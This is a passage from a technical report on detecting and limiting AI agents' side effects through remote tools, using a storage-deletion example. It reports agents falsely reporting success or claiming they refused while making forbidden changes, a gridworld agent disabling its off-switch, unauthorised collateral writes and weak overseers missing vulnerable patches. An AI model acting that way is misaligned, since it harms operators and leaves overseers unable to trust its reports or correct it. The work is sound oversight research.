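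If the simulation is accurate, the intermediary's later behaviour counts as the agent's impact whenever it would not have happened without the call. The formulas treat a program that automatically removes the backups the same as an engineer at the provider who sees an orphaned snapshot and decides to delete it. This seems right for programs, since otherwise an agent could avoid the penalty for any amount of damage by getting a tool to do it. It is less clearly right for people, because an agent penalised for everything others do in response to it has a reason to limit what they can do.

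A penalty on the agent's own abilities can also miss abilities that the agent passes to another actor. Armstrong explores this objection in *Subagents and impact measures*. In *From Emergence to Reversibility*, Han and Boyle (2026) contrast AUP, which protects a single agent's future options, with their own aim of preserving a supervisor's ability to intervene in a whole group of agents.

### The gridworld experiments of 2018 and 2019

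The early evidence for these methods is now mainly of historical interest. It comes from gridworlds, which are simulated boards where an agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues computed reachability between all pairs of states, which they acknowledged was impractical in more complex environments.

Turner and colleagues used five such worlds, each with one side effect to avoid. Agents that planned ahead using AUP and the stepwise baseline avoided all five. A version with the starting-state baseline failed two tests, including one in which it blocked a moving pallet that it should have left alone. A version with the inaction baseline put the rescued vase back on the belt. Relative reachability also led the agent to put the vase back, and it failed to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests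 if it used their baseline and penalised gains as well as losses, so the results reflect those design choices more than the difference between states and goals.

The failure most relevant to hidden services came from a version of AUP that learned by trial and error, without simulating ahead. It passed four tests but disabled the off-switch in the fifth, where the shutdown was delayed and the agent's single-step comparison captured too little of the difference.

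The agents that planned ahead had perfect models of their worlds. Krakovna and colleagues also used a perfect model to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. These experiments therefore compared penalties only when predictions were correct, and did not test what a penalty does when the agent's predictions are wrong, as they normally are for an agent that calls a remote service.

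### The penalty in the storage example

Suppose the agent in the storage example gets a task reward of 0.5 for freeing the space, and λ is 1 with no scaling. The two auxiliary goals are running tests and restoring the production data. Running tests has a value of 1 now and 0.9 after the deletion, because somebody would first have to create a new volume. Restoring the production data has a value of 1 with the backups and 0 without them, assuming the production database fails right after the call, before anyone has made another copy.

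| | Do nothing | Delete, according to the agent's model | Delete, as the service really behaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of running tests | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Value of restoring production data | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Task reward | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score | 0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

The agent relies on the documentation, calculates a score of 0.4 and deletes the volume. With a correct model, it would have calculated −0.6 and left the volume alone. The formula, the auxiliary goals and λ are the same in both columns, so the error comes entirely from the agent's model of the storage service.

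A more cautious agent might allow for some probability q that the deletion also removes the backups. The expected value of restoring the data is then 1 − q, the penalty is 0.1 + q and the score is 0.4 − q. The agent deletes the volume whenever q is below 0.4.

A 39% chance of losing the only backups is far too great a risk to take for some disk space. The threshold is this high because the example gives running tests and restoring production data equal weight. If the designer makes restoration count a hundred times as much, the penalty becomes 0.1 + 100q and the agent deletes only if q is below 0.4%. Dividing the penalty by SCALE, which is 2 here, would instead raise the original threshold from 40% to 90%.

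Increasing λ also makes the agent more cautious, but less selectively. The agent deletes a volume when q is below 0.5/λ − 0.1, so the threshold falls to 0.025 when λ is 4. When λ is 5, the agent gains nothing by deleting a volume, even if it is certain that the deletion is harmless. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who gradually lowers λ may jump straight from an agent that does nothing to one that acts unsafely. This jump is unavoidable for an agent that fully trusts the documentation. Its model gives the same penalty of 0.1 to a harmless deletion and a disastrous one, so at any value of λ the agent is willing to make both deletions or neither.

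Choosing the auxiliary goals poses a similar problem. The penalty of 1.1 depends on someone having thought to include restoring production data as a goal. Random goals would not reliably replace that foresight, because they can depend only on things in the agent's description of the world. If that description omits backups, no auxiliary goal will reflect their loss. Turner and colleagues speculated that a few task-related goals would be enough when the agent sees only part of its environment, but they did not test this.

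Experience may not correct the agent's estimate of q. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) distinguishes side effects that an agent can observe fully, partly or not at all, and notes that an agent can observe an effect without recognising it as a side effect. In the storage example, the agent sees only "success" each time, so every deletion makes it more confident, whether or not backups were lost. An accurate effect declaration from the provider would move q to 0 or 1.

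### Pessimism and its cost

If the agent has no good estimate of q, it could assume the worst. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen, 2020) describes an idealised agent that considers a set of models of the world and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. A single parameter controls how pessimistic the agent is by changing the size of the set. Cohen proves that, under an assumption about the agent's models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an "unprecedented" event of the kind its designers worry about, even if they cannot specify that kind precisely.

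In the storage example, a pessimistic agent would use the highest value of q in its set of models. If the service always removes the backups under one of those models, the agent never deletes any volume, even though the great majority contain nothing of value.

The operator may not have the numbers needed to judge whether this caution is worthwhile. Suppose that one volume in a hundred holds the only backups. With the original weights, an agent that deletes all hundred gets a total score of 99 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 39, while one that refuses gets 0. If restoring production data counts a hundred times as much, the single bad deletion scores −99.6 and the total is −60, so refusing is better. An operator probably has a fair idea of how much its backups are worth, but is much less likely to know how often a provider keeps them in an unexpected place.

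In simulations, pessimism can also reduce the reward an agent earns. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), an agent repeatedly chose between actions that could kill it, and a guardrail rejected any action whose estimated probability of harm was too high. One cautious version rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. Loosening the threshold did not help much because this guardrail tended to overestimate the harm. A less cautious version prevented all deaths at strict thresholds but allowed many at looser ones.

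Cohen's agent avoids permanent paralysis by sometimes deferring to a mentor, such as a person or an existing policy known to be safe. In theory, the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor and almost stops deferring. This would help with the storage service only if the mentor knew more than the agent. An engineer who had read the same documentation would probably have approved the deletion too.

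Refusing to act can itself cause harm. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent driving on a motorway would probably crash if it did nothing, so inaction is a bad baseline. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a guardrail that withholds an AI system's output if that output would raise the predicted odds of harm too much compared with abstaining. The paper also notes that the threshold needs separate analysis where abstaining is risky. If the operator's disk fills up because the agent will not delete anything, the production database may stop accepting new data.

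Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a signal that the agent should ask its designer for feedback, rather than as a reason to refuse. This seems more practical than assuming the worst about every tool. The operator could assume the worst only about destructive calls to tools whose effects nobody has declared or tested, and ask a person about those calls. Like the mentor, that person would help only if they knew more than the agent.

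### Penalties for language-model agents

Current agents certainly cause side effects for a penalty to prevent: in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised one. But nobody can supply an exact table of what a language-model agent could still achieve on each auxiliary goal after every possible tool call. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replaced those values with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models, rules or any other program that outputs a number. At each step t their method works as follows:

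1. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility U(a). One of them is a conservative baseline a₀, such as doing nothing.
2. Each overseer i gives every action a score q_i(a). The penalty is the total difference from the baseline's scores: Δ(a) = Σ |q_i(a) − q_i(a₀)|.
3. The system carries out the action with the highest value of U(a) − λ_t × Δ(a).
4. The system observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1, where 0 means that nothing bad happened, and updates λ: λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α).

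The operator chooses α, the average loss it will tolerate, and η, the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a complete failure raises λ by 0.285 and each safe action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe actions therefore cancel one failure, which matches the target of one failure in twenty actions.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss up to step t is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1)

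where λ₀ is the initial value of λ and λ̄ is a value high enough that the agent always chooses the baseline. The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary has chosen. It does require that the baseline action never causes a loss, that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the baseline, and that the system observes the losses.

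The storage example violates the last condition. After the deletion, the system would record a loss of 0 and lower λ, so the call that destroyed the backups would make the agent slightly less cautious. The proof can allow for delays if they have a known limit, and for errors in the recorded losses if they average out to zero. Hidden losses meet neither condition, because the operator might not discover them for months, if ever, and the errors always make losses look smaller. The method therefore controls only the losses that someone notices. If the operator notices one failure in four, the method can meet a 5% target while the true failure rate is 20%.

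In the main experiment, the researchers planted the failures themselves, so they always knew whether a loss had occurred. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. The most thorough patch had a 50% chance of containing a deliberate vulnerability, while the most minimal one was always clean and served as the baseline. Ten overseers running the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch after seeing it with four random files from the project.

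Without oversight, the system always chose the most thorough patch. It deployed a vulnerability in 55.0% of cases and solved 29.0% of the issues. With a target of 5%, it deployed vulnerabilities in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the issues. With a target of 25%, it deployed them in 21.0% of cases and solved 19.7%. The method kept close to its targets, but at the 5% target it solved only 2.3 percentage points more issues than always choosing the minimal patch. About half of the thorough patches had no vulnerability, so the overseers evidently could not reliably tell them from the vulnerable ones.

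The trade-off was better in a text-based adventure game with ethical choices. The researchers set a target violation rate of 15%, and the agent's rate was 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without oversight, while it earned about the same reward. Overman and Bayati add that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes because it controls a long-run average. An operator could still lose its only backups while the average stayed low.

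Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, tested a simpler penalty. Two agents worked on separate tasks in a shared code repository, and each owned some of the files. When an agent needed a change in a file it did not own, a reviewer was supposed to make it. If the reviewer was unavailable, the file's owner often made the change instead, which the paper calls a favour. In the "trap" tasks, the most obvious version of the change broke an absent team's service, but a more careful version harmed nobody.

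The penalty consisted of an instruction in the prompt and repeated reports of lost points. Agents normally earned 10 points for each hidden test that their own work passed. In the penalty condition, every agent also lost 10 points for each failed test belonging to an absent team, and the agents received a record of their losses before and after each task. Nobody trained the model on the new score or calculated a deviation from a baseline.

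The experiment ran OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna through 200 trap tasks in each condition. With the penalty, the proportion of favours that caused harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the proportion of tasks with any favour fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. Choudhury and colleagues also tried automatic feedback without a penalty. The "raw" version reported which of the absent teams' tests had failed and which edited files were responsible, while the "causal" version also identified the exact change. The published rates correspond to these numbers of tasks:

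| Condition | Favours | Harmful favours | Harmless favours | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 155 | 68 | 87 | 43.9% |
| Penalty | 141 | 34 | 107 | 24.1% |
| Raw feedback | 165 | 42 | 123 | 25.5% |
| Causal feedback | 174 | 36 | 138 | 20.7% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours and increased the number of harmless ones, so the agents were not simply helping less. In one task, an agent without the penalty changed a shared function to produce ten-character codes for every service that used it. With the penalty, the agent added an optional length setting and left the default at eight. The agents were also sometimes too cautious, and in one case an agent endorsed a harmless change but did not make it.

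Causal feedback prevented almost as many harmful favours as the penalty and allowed many more harmless ones. This suggests that much of the penalty's benefit may have come from telling the agents about the damage rather than from deducting points. The experiment cannot separate these effects, because the penalty condition always included reports of harm.

A strict rule was safer but reduced task success much more. In a related experiment on a mixture of trap and harmless tasks, Choudhury and colleagues told agents to make only the changes that their own tasks required. The favours stopped completely, and the agents that had depended on them stopped succeeding. The share of favours that were harmful also varied by model. In the main experiments, which had no penalty, at most 1.4% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's favours on trap tasks were harmful, compared with 25% to 75% for the other three models.

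These agents could read the files in the repository, so a careful agent could often work out what a change would break. The researchers could also run the absent teams' tests after every task and report the failures. In the storage example, no such test runs after a deletion unless the operator has set one up.

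## Finding out what a call changed

To detect a side effect, someone has to compare what changed with what the agent had permission to change:

side effects = observed changes \ authorised changes

The backslash means "except for". The check raises false alarms if the list of authorised changes is too short, and misses damage if the list of observed changes is too short. The second problem is the usual one with a remote service. The observed changes can come from snapshots of the data, a replay of the agent's recorded writes, a comparison with an untouched copy, or queries to the service after the call.

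### Snapshots before and after

The most thorough method is to copy all the data before the agent starts, copy it again when the agent has finished, and compare the two. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, do this with replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. They store each service's data as tables of records with permanent identifiers, so every change falls into one of these groups:

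- *added*: the identifier appears only in the second snapshot;
- *deleted*: the identifier appears only in the first;
- *modified*: the identifier appears in both, with different contents.

For each task, the benchmark lists the required changes and a few fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. Any other change counts as a side effect and fails the run, so the test's designer doesn't have to imagine every possible accident. *ComplexMCP* (2026) also counts changes to data that should have stayed the same.

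Tests that look only for the requested outcome can miss most of the damage. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, compared full database snapshots from 2,128 runs of nine models. In the main task, the agent was supposed to stop and wait for a board to approve a change to an IT system. The original checker tested only whether an incident had been reopened and whether the change still had the right status. Three models reserved for the final test did damage in 20 runs, and the checker passed 18 of them because the agents had edited fields it didn't check, such as the implementation plan. Across all seven models that did damage in this task, the checker passed 19 of 39 damaging runs.

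The agents' own statements could be just as misleading. Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs while saying it had refused. This seems specific to that model family, since two of the reserved models made the same false claim in only one of their 16 damaging runs.

A pair of snapshots misses any change made and reversed between them. If an agent publishes a private file and withdraws it a minute later, the snapshots match, even though somebody may have read the file. Snapshots also cover only the tables that someone chose to copy. Pysklo and colleagues leave out services' internal side effects, such as notifications and caching, because the agent cannot see them and they do not affect the benchmark's scores. That is reasonable for a test of an agent's skill, but it would also leave out the removal of the backups in the storage example, which is an internal side effect.

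### Replaying the agent's writes

An operator that cannot copy a service's database still has a record of what its agent did. SABench, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, works from this record. It contains 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and each task comes with a starting state, a goal and a set of authorised writes. After a run, a program extracts the agent's successful writes and replays them on the starting state to see whether the agent met the goal. It then calculates the "collateral damage":

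CD = W \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit)

W is the set of writes the agent made, and A_explicit is the set the user authorised. A_implicit covers only marking an email as read when the agent replies to it or otherwise handles it.

In one task, the user asks the agent to answer a client's emailed complaint about a timeout. Four of the eleven models answered the email, which met the goal, but also commented on a related internal ticket. Nobody had authorised the comment, so it counts as collateral damage.

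The eleven models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each attempted every task once. Collateral damage occurred in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Among runs that met the goal, 12.8% caused collateral damage.

The 12.8% figure depends heavily on 45 tasks in which the request was ambiguous, for example because two emails matched the user's description, and the agent was supposed to ask before writing anything. These tasks had no goal to check, so the program counted the goal as met whatever the agent did. They account for 192 of the 252 runs that were counted as successful but caused collateral damage. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs caused collateral damage.

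Ambiguity also explains the benchmark's finding that collateral damage was about twice as common when the target was linked to other items. The last column below is calculated from the published rates and task counts.

| Situation | All tasks | Ambiguous tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated target | 9.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| Outside recipients within reach | 11.0% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Target in a series, thread or hierarchy | 22.1% | 76.1% | 8.5% |
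| Related items in several tools | 21.0% | 62.2% | 6.9% |

Links between items made a very large difference when the request was ambiguous, but no obvious difference when it was clear. Each row has only 8 to 13 ambiguous tasks, though, so a few unusual ones could have a big influence on the result.

People's judgements of what the user had authorised mostly matched the benchmark's. Three annotators judged 106 writes without knowing the program's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78, and that majority matched the program's verdict on 72 of them. They reached no clear majority on the other 28, so even a careful operator will have trouble writing a complete authorisation set.

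Telling agents to ask for confirmation before any external write, or any write to something the user had not named, reduced collateral damage by 52% to 71% in the three models tested. It also lowered the share of runs that met the goal by 13 to 17 percentage points.

These rates describe an earlier generation of models, but the method still has a limitation. A replay starts from the agent's recorded writes and applies the rules written for each tool. In the storage example, a replay based on the documentation would delete the volume and leave the backups in place. It would find no side effect, because it would repeat the error in the documentation that misled the agent.

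### Comparing with an untouched copy

A simple comparison of snapshots attributes to the agent everything that changed while it was working. This would include, for example, the storage service's nightly deletion of expired log files. The operator could ignore log files, but would then miss any that the agent deleted.

Khurdi identified which fields to ignore by replaying the same actions on fresh databases. Only the timestamp columns differed, so ignoring them was safe. This method does not work when a background process affects the same values as the agent. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) constructs an extreme case by mixing random background motion into every value that a simulated robot observes. A more ordinary case is the free space on a shared disk, which depends on both the agent's deletions and other users' uploads.

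Comparing against an untouched copy solves this problem. The tester starts two copies from the same snapshot, makes the call in only one, lets the same amount of time pass in both, and compares the results. This experiment implements the inaction baseline. The log files disappear from both copies, so their disappearance doesn't show up as a difference.

The copies have to match in every detail that affects what happens next. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes this kind of branching in a physics simulator. The snapshots record how long objects have been touching as well as where they are, because success in many of the simulator's levels depends on sustained contact. A copy of the storage service would need the same clean-up schedule, pending jobs and activity from other customers. If the backups disappeared two days after the deletion, both copies would have to run for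 at least two days.

Only the provider can make such a copy. An operator can open a test account and delete a volume there, but that volume will not contain the operator's production backups.

An agent's behavior also varies between runs, so a few clean tests on a copy are a poor substitute for checking the real call. No model in Khurdi's study did damage on every attempt at a task. For 13 combinations of model and task where damage sometimes occurred, a single run showed no damage 80% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in 5 of 32 runs of the main task, so a tester would need about 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing damage at least once.

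### Asking the service afterwards

A read-back is a query made after the call. Any customer can make one if the service offers a suitable query, but the reply covers only what the customer asked about and may be out of date. Reading the final state as well as the agent's record can still reveal more harms. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) examined 127 confirmed harms. AI judges caught 66 from either source alone, 33 only from the state and 10 only from the record, and missed the other 18.

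Weaker agents often don't check whether a call took effect. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 open-weight models an ambiguous reply to a request that would change something. Each task had two versions, one in which the request had taken effect and one in which it had not. Agents received the ambiguous reply in 310 episodes. In 235 of these, they neither successfully queried the affected item nor successfully repeated the operation, and in 214 of those 235 they submitted the task anyway. Agents met the goal in 67 of 180 episodes when the request had taken effect and in 14 of 180 when it had not.

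In the storage example, the result depends more on who runs the check than on which check they run:

| Check | Run by the operator | Run by the storage service |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots | The volume is gone; the backups are missing too, if the service lists them | The volume, the backups and some log files are gone |
| Replay of the agent's writes | The agent deleted one volume, as authorised | The same, unless the replay uses the service's real code and data |
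| Untouched copy | Not possible | The volume and the backups are gone |
| Read-back about the volume | The volume is gone | The volume is gone |

### How well careful agents check

Researchers have tested read-backs most thoroughly on one side effect, duplicate actions. After a payment request times out, for example, an agent must either retry and risk a second charge or not retry and risk no charge at all. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied this choice with LIMBO, a benchmark that simulates six services: social media, billing, tickets, email, a database and software deployment.

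LIMBO grades each episode against an effect ledger, a record of every change the services committed. The ledger is kept where the effects happen, and the agent cannot read it. Unlike a pair of snapshots, it includes changes the agent later reversed, so a second charge counts as a duplicate even after a refund.

Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models and introduced faults into most of the episodes. The table gives the results for the six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

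| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| It ran, but the reply got lost | A timeout | 0.5% |
| It ran, but the server reported an internal error | An error | 8% |
| It was still in flight and ran 90 seconds after the agent sent it | A timeout | 56% |
| It arrived twice and ran twice | Success | 74% |

When a reply got lost, the agents usually checked whether the request had taken effect, saw that it had and moved on. But the same check found nothing if the request was still pending. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 posted an announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, did not find the announcement and posted it again. The original post then went through as well, and the agent reported the task complete.

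Double delivery produced no error, so the agents had no particular reason to check, and by then a check would have come too late. The strong models' rates were almost identical, at 74% or 75%, which suggests that a better model would not help. Differences between models accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates when a read-back could show what had happened, but only 8% when it could not. In the latter case, the tool's contract, meaning what the service allows a caller to do and see, accounted for 81%.

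These agents had an explicit instruction to perform every action exactly once. Li removed it for six models, some of them weaker. Duplicates rose from 12% to 22% when a read-back could show whether the action had run, and from 58% to 71% when the request was still in flight. Software that automatically repeats failed requests reduced the share of episodes in which every required action ran exactly once from 72% to 50%, because it created duplicates before the model saw any error.

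Agents rarely reported the duplicates. Of the 1,279 episodes with at least one duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed in 90%. In 80% of the 1,279, it also listed no action as uncertain, so a person reading the report would have had no reason to investigate.

An unreliable read-back can be worse than none. The strong models duplicated 28% to 31% of the actions that they could check but not safely repeat, compared with 13% of those that they could not check, for which they usually asked a human for help. This comparison overstates the benefit of asking for help, because the simulated human could see the true outcome.

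Li's services were simulated and the faults were introduced deliberately, so the rates measure what agents do after a fault but not how often such faults occur.

### Why checking cannot guarantee a single execution

Li proves that no amount of checking can rule out duplicates if a request may remain in flight indefinitely. The proof relies on observation equivalence. Two hidden outcomes s and s′ are observation-equivalent for a response o if

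P(o | s) = P(o | s′)

and every query made before the request's effect becomes visible also returns the same result under both. For example, a timeout is equally likely whether the request never ran or will run later, and until it runs and shows up, every query comes back empty in both cases.

Suppose a request times out at time t₀, and repeating it would have a further effect. The original request may never run, or it may run after a delay δ and its effect take a further time λ to appear in queries. Consider any agent that acts only on what it observes and always completes the task within time T when the original request never runs.

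1. In the first world, the agent can complete the task only by sending the request again, so it does this by t₀ + T.
2. In the second world, the effect of the original request stays invisible until t₀ + δ + λ. Until then, the agent observes the same things as in the first world.
3. If δ is greater than T + λ, the agent has no evidence of the original request by the time it would send the second one. It therefore sends the second one in this world too.
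4. The original request also runs, and the action happens twice.

For example, if the query lag is two minutes, an agent that always finishes within ten minutes will duplicate any request that runs more than twelve minutes late. A more intelligent agent can't avoid this, because the proof applies to every policy based on the same observations.

The agent can avoid creating a duplicate by not resending the request. When the original request was still in flight and the agent never resent it, only 1% of 84 episodes had a duplicate. But if the original request never ran, the task remains undone.

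The agent can also avoid this problem if it knows that every request runs within some maximum delay Δ, by waiting until t₀ + Δ + λ before checking. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a policy with Δ set to 60 seconds succeeded in 43% of episodes, while one with Δ set to 120 seconds succeeded in 99%. When delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours, a policy with Δ set to an hour succeeded in only 84% of episodes, and the average episode took 50 minutes. Li notes that few real services document a maximum delay.

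Some agents waited without being told to, but all 123 episodes in which the agent waited at least a minute before repeating the request ended in a duplicate. Nearly all of these agents waited for the documented query lag but counted it from the error, when the lag starts only once the request runs. An email that goes out after 90 seconds and takes another 120 seconds to appear in the Sent folder won't show up there for three and a half minutes.

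### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a particular volume is naturally idempotent, but charging a card isn't. An idempotency key gives any operation this property. The caller attaches a unique string to the request and reuses it for every retry. The service carries out the request at most once per key and returns the original outcome for any repeat.

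Li's second proposition is that an agent gets exactly one execution if it repeats a request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement. At most one copy can take effect because every copy, including any still in flight, carries the same key. At least one does because the agent keeps trying until the service acknowledges the request, though the service must also resume where it stopped if a fault interrupts a batch. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* points out that either guarantee is fairly easy to provide alone, since a caller can send a request only once or keep sending it until it gets an answer.

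With a key, the agent never has to work out whether the service carried out its request. The service already has a record of this and can use the key to find it.

Keys worked well in practice too. When Li changed the simulated services so that every action that needed a key accepted one, four models attached keys in 98% of episodes without any special prompting. Their overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%, with drops from 61% to 9% for requests still in flight and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries. The remaining failures came from misusing keys. None of the 432 repeated requests that kept their original key caused a duplicate, but 68% of the 56 whose first attempt had no key did, as did both requests where the agent changed the key.

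*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) shows why the key has to stay the same. Suppose a query about a timed-out request returns "not found". Three situations are consistent with this result, and the table shows how many times the action eventually happens in each.

| Agent's next step | Original never ran | Original still running | Original ran but is not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send again with the same key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
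| Send again with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Do not send again | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified if a valid key protects it, or if the evidence rules out that the original attempt is still running or had any effect. By this standard, a retry that happens to cause no duplicate can still be a mistake.

One of their experiments suggests that software, rather than the model, should choose the key. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one. Luna used the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid one a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

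AWS advises agent developers to calculate the key from the workflow's identifier, the type of task and the contents of the request, so that a repeat produces the same key. The formula in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) also includes the current time interval, so that the service doesn't mistake a new, identical order for a repeat of yesterday's. But if the software recalculates the key for each attempt, a retry that falls in the next interval gets a new key and is no longer protected against duplication.

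Services limit what their idempotency keys guarantee. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that Stripe may remove a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and that reusing a removed key starts a new request. Stripe also rejects a request that reuses a key with different parameters. Shopify's *idempotent requests* lists card payments and subscription billing among the operations that accept keys. MCP's `idempotentHint` labels a tool as safe to repeat but does not make it safe.

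The provider also has to save the key and the request's effect together. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a service that does this in a single database transaction, so that either both are saved or neither is. A caller that loses the reply can then look up the key to find out what happened. The system in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), which logs decisions about agents' actions, saved the key and the log entry separately. If the database committed the log entry but its confirmation got lost, the system released the key, and a retry would have created a second entry. The researchers found this flaw by reading the code, and no duplicate occurred in their tests.

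Keys prevent only repeated effects. In the storage example, a key would ensure that the service destroyed the backups exactly once.

### What a caller cannot detect

Observation equivalence applies to side effects of every kind. In the storage example, there are two possible worlds after the call: the backups are gone, or they are intact. Suppose that the reply and every query the operator makes are the same in both. Any detector that works from these observations must then raise an alarm with the same probability a in both worlds. It misses the loss with probability 1 − a and raises a false alarm with probability a, so

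miss rate + false alarm rate = 1

A detector that never raises an alarm also has rates that add up to 1, so the best detector is no more informative than that one. A stronger model or more detailed logs on the operator's side would not change this. The operator needs an observation that differs between the two worlds.

Sometimes it can get one. If the operator tries to restore its production data on a spare machine, this succeeds in one world and fails in the other. An operator that does this every week would discover the loss within a week, but would not know which of that week's calls caused it. This is probably the most useful precaution in the storage example, because it tests what the operator cares about and works even if nobody suspects the deletion.

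If every available query would return the same result in both possible states, only the intermediary can tell which one is real. PocketOS was in this position for most of a weekend because it had no query that would have revealed Railway's off-site copies.

An effect ledger kept by the provider would make such questions easier to answer, but only if it covered the systems where the effects occur. The storage service's ledger would not record any snapshot deletions by its disk supplier.

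## Recording the chain from request to effect

If a weekly restore test fails in the storage example, the operator still has to identify which of perhaps hundreds of calls since the last successful test destroyed the backups. Somebody has to trace the missing backups to a deletion, then to a request, an agent and an instruction. This is possible only if each company kept suitable records before anyone knew about the problem, and if somebody can match the companies' records with each other.

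### Provenance as a graph

The provenance of a thing is the record of which inputs, decisions and actors it came from. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a specification from the consortium behind many web standards, represents provenance as a graph with these types of node:

- An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a request or a disk volume.
- An *activity* takes place over time and uses, changes or produces entities.
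- An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. It can be a person, an organisation or a program, so "actor" is a less confusing word when AI agents are also involved.

The table gives the graph for the storage example. It splits the agent's work into a step that chooses the call and a step that closes the task.

| PROV statement | Meaning | Who can record it first-hand |
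|---|---|---|
| `actedOnBehalfOf(agent, operator)` | The agent works for the operator | Operator |
| `used(choice, instruction)` | The agent had the instruction when it chose the call | Operator |
| `wasGeneratedBy(request, choice)` | That choice produced the deletion request | Operator |
| `used(deletion, request)` | The deletion job acted on the request | Service |
| `wasAssociatedWith(deletion, service)` | The service was responsible for the job | Service |
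| `wasInvalidatedBy(volume, deletion)` | The job destroyed the test volume | Service |
| `wasInvalidatedBy(backups, deletion)` | The job destroyed the backups | Service |
| `wasGeneratedBy(reply, deletion)` | The job produced the reply "success" | Service |
| `used(closing, reply)` | The agent had the reply when it closed the task | Operator |

An investigator with the whole graph can start at the backups and trace back through the deletion, the request and the choice to the instruction. The operator can guess most of the service's statements from the reply, but has no reason to guess the one about the backups. After the failed restore, the operator can add that something invalidated the backups and leave the activity blank, which PROV allows. Attribution then means identifying that activity.

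If the service removed the backups in a separate clean-up job two days later, the record would also need a `wasStartedBy` statement linking the clean-up to the deletion. Without that link, the clean-up would look like routine maintenance.

In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extended this vocabulary with types for prompts, model calls and tool runs. They applied it to a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Before the printer adds each layer, a physics model predicts the results of several settings, a program scores them, and an agent running GPT-4o picks one. Each decision influences the next, so one error can spread through the whole part. If a decision looks wrong, one query can trace it back to the prompt and sensor data, and another can find the later layers it affected.

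To capture this, a developer adds a line above the code of each tool and wraps the model in software that records its prompts and responses. This works well for a laboratory that controls all the software, but customers of the storage service cannot add a line to its deletion tool. The evaluation was also preliminary. The live link between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished, so Souza and colleagues used a workflow that imitated the planned one to show which questions the graph could answer. They did not measure how much the recording slowed the system or how many events it missed.

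### What to record about each tool call

A useful record of a tool call needs at least the following items:

- **Instruction:** what the user or operator asked for, because a change is a side effect only relative to a task.
- **Agent and model:** the exact version of each, because either can behave differently after an update.
- **Tool:** its name and the version that the provider announced, which may stay the same when the code changes.
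- **Arguments:** the exact values that the agent sent.
- **Credential:** an identifier for the token, but never the token itself.
- **Approval:** who approved the call, if anyone, and what information they saw.
- **Result:** the reply as the agent received it.
- **Later uses:** which later steps had the result as an input.

For the storage example, the operator's record might look like this:

```
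time:         2026-11-03T14:02:11Z
instruction:  Free some space on our storage account
agent:        storage-helper 2.3
model:        example-model-2026-10
tool:         delete_volume, server version 5.1
arguments:    volume_id = vol-test-7
credential:   token no. 18, may delete volumes
approval:     none required
result:       success
later uses:   step 9, which closed the task
trace:        00-7c1e5a0942d84b6f9e30b8a1c5d2f647-a3f09b62d17e48c5-01
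```

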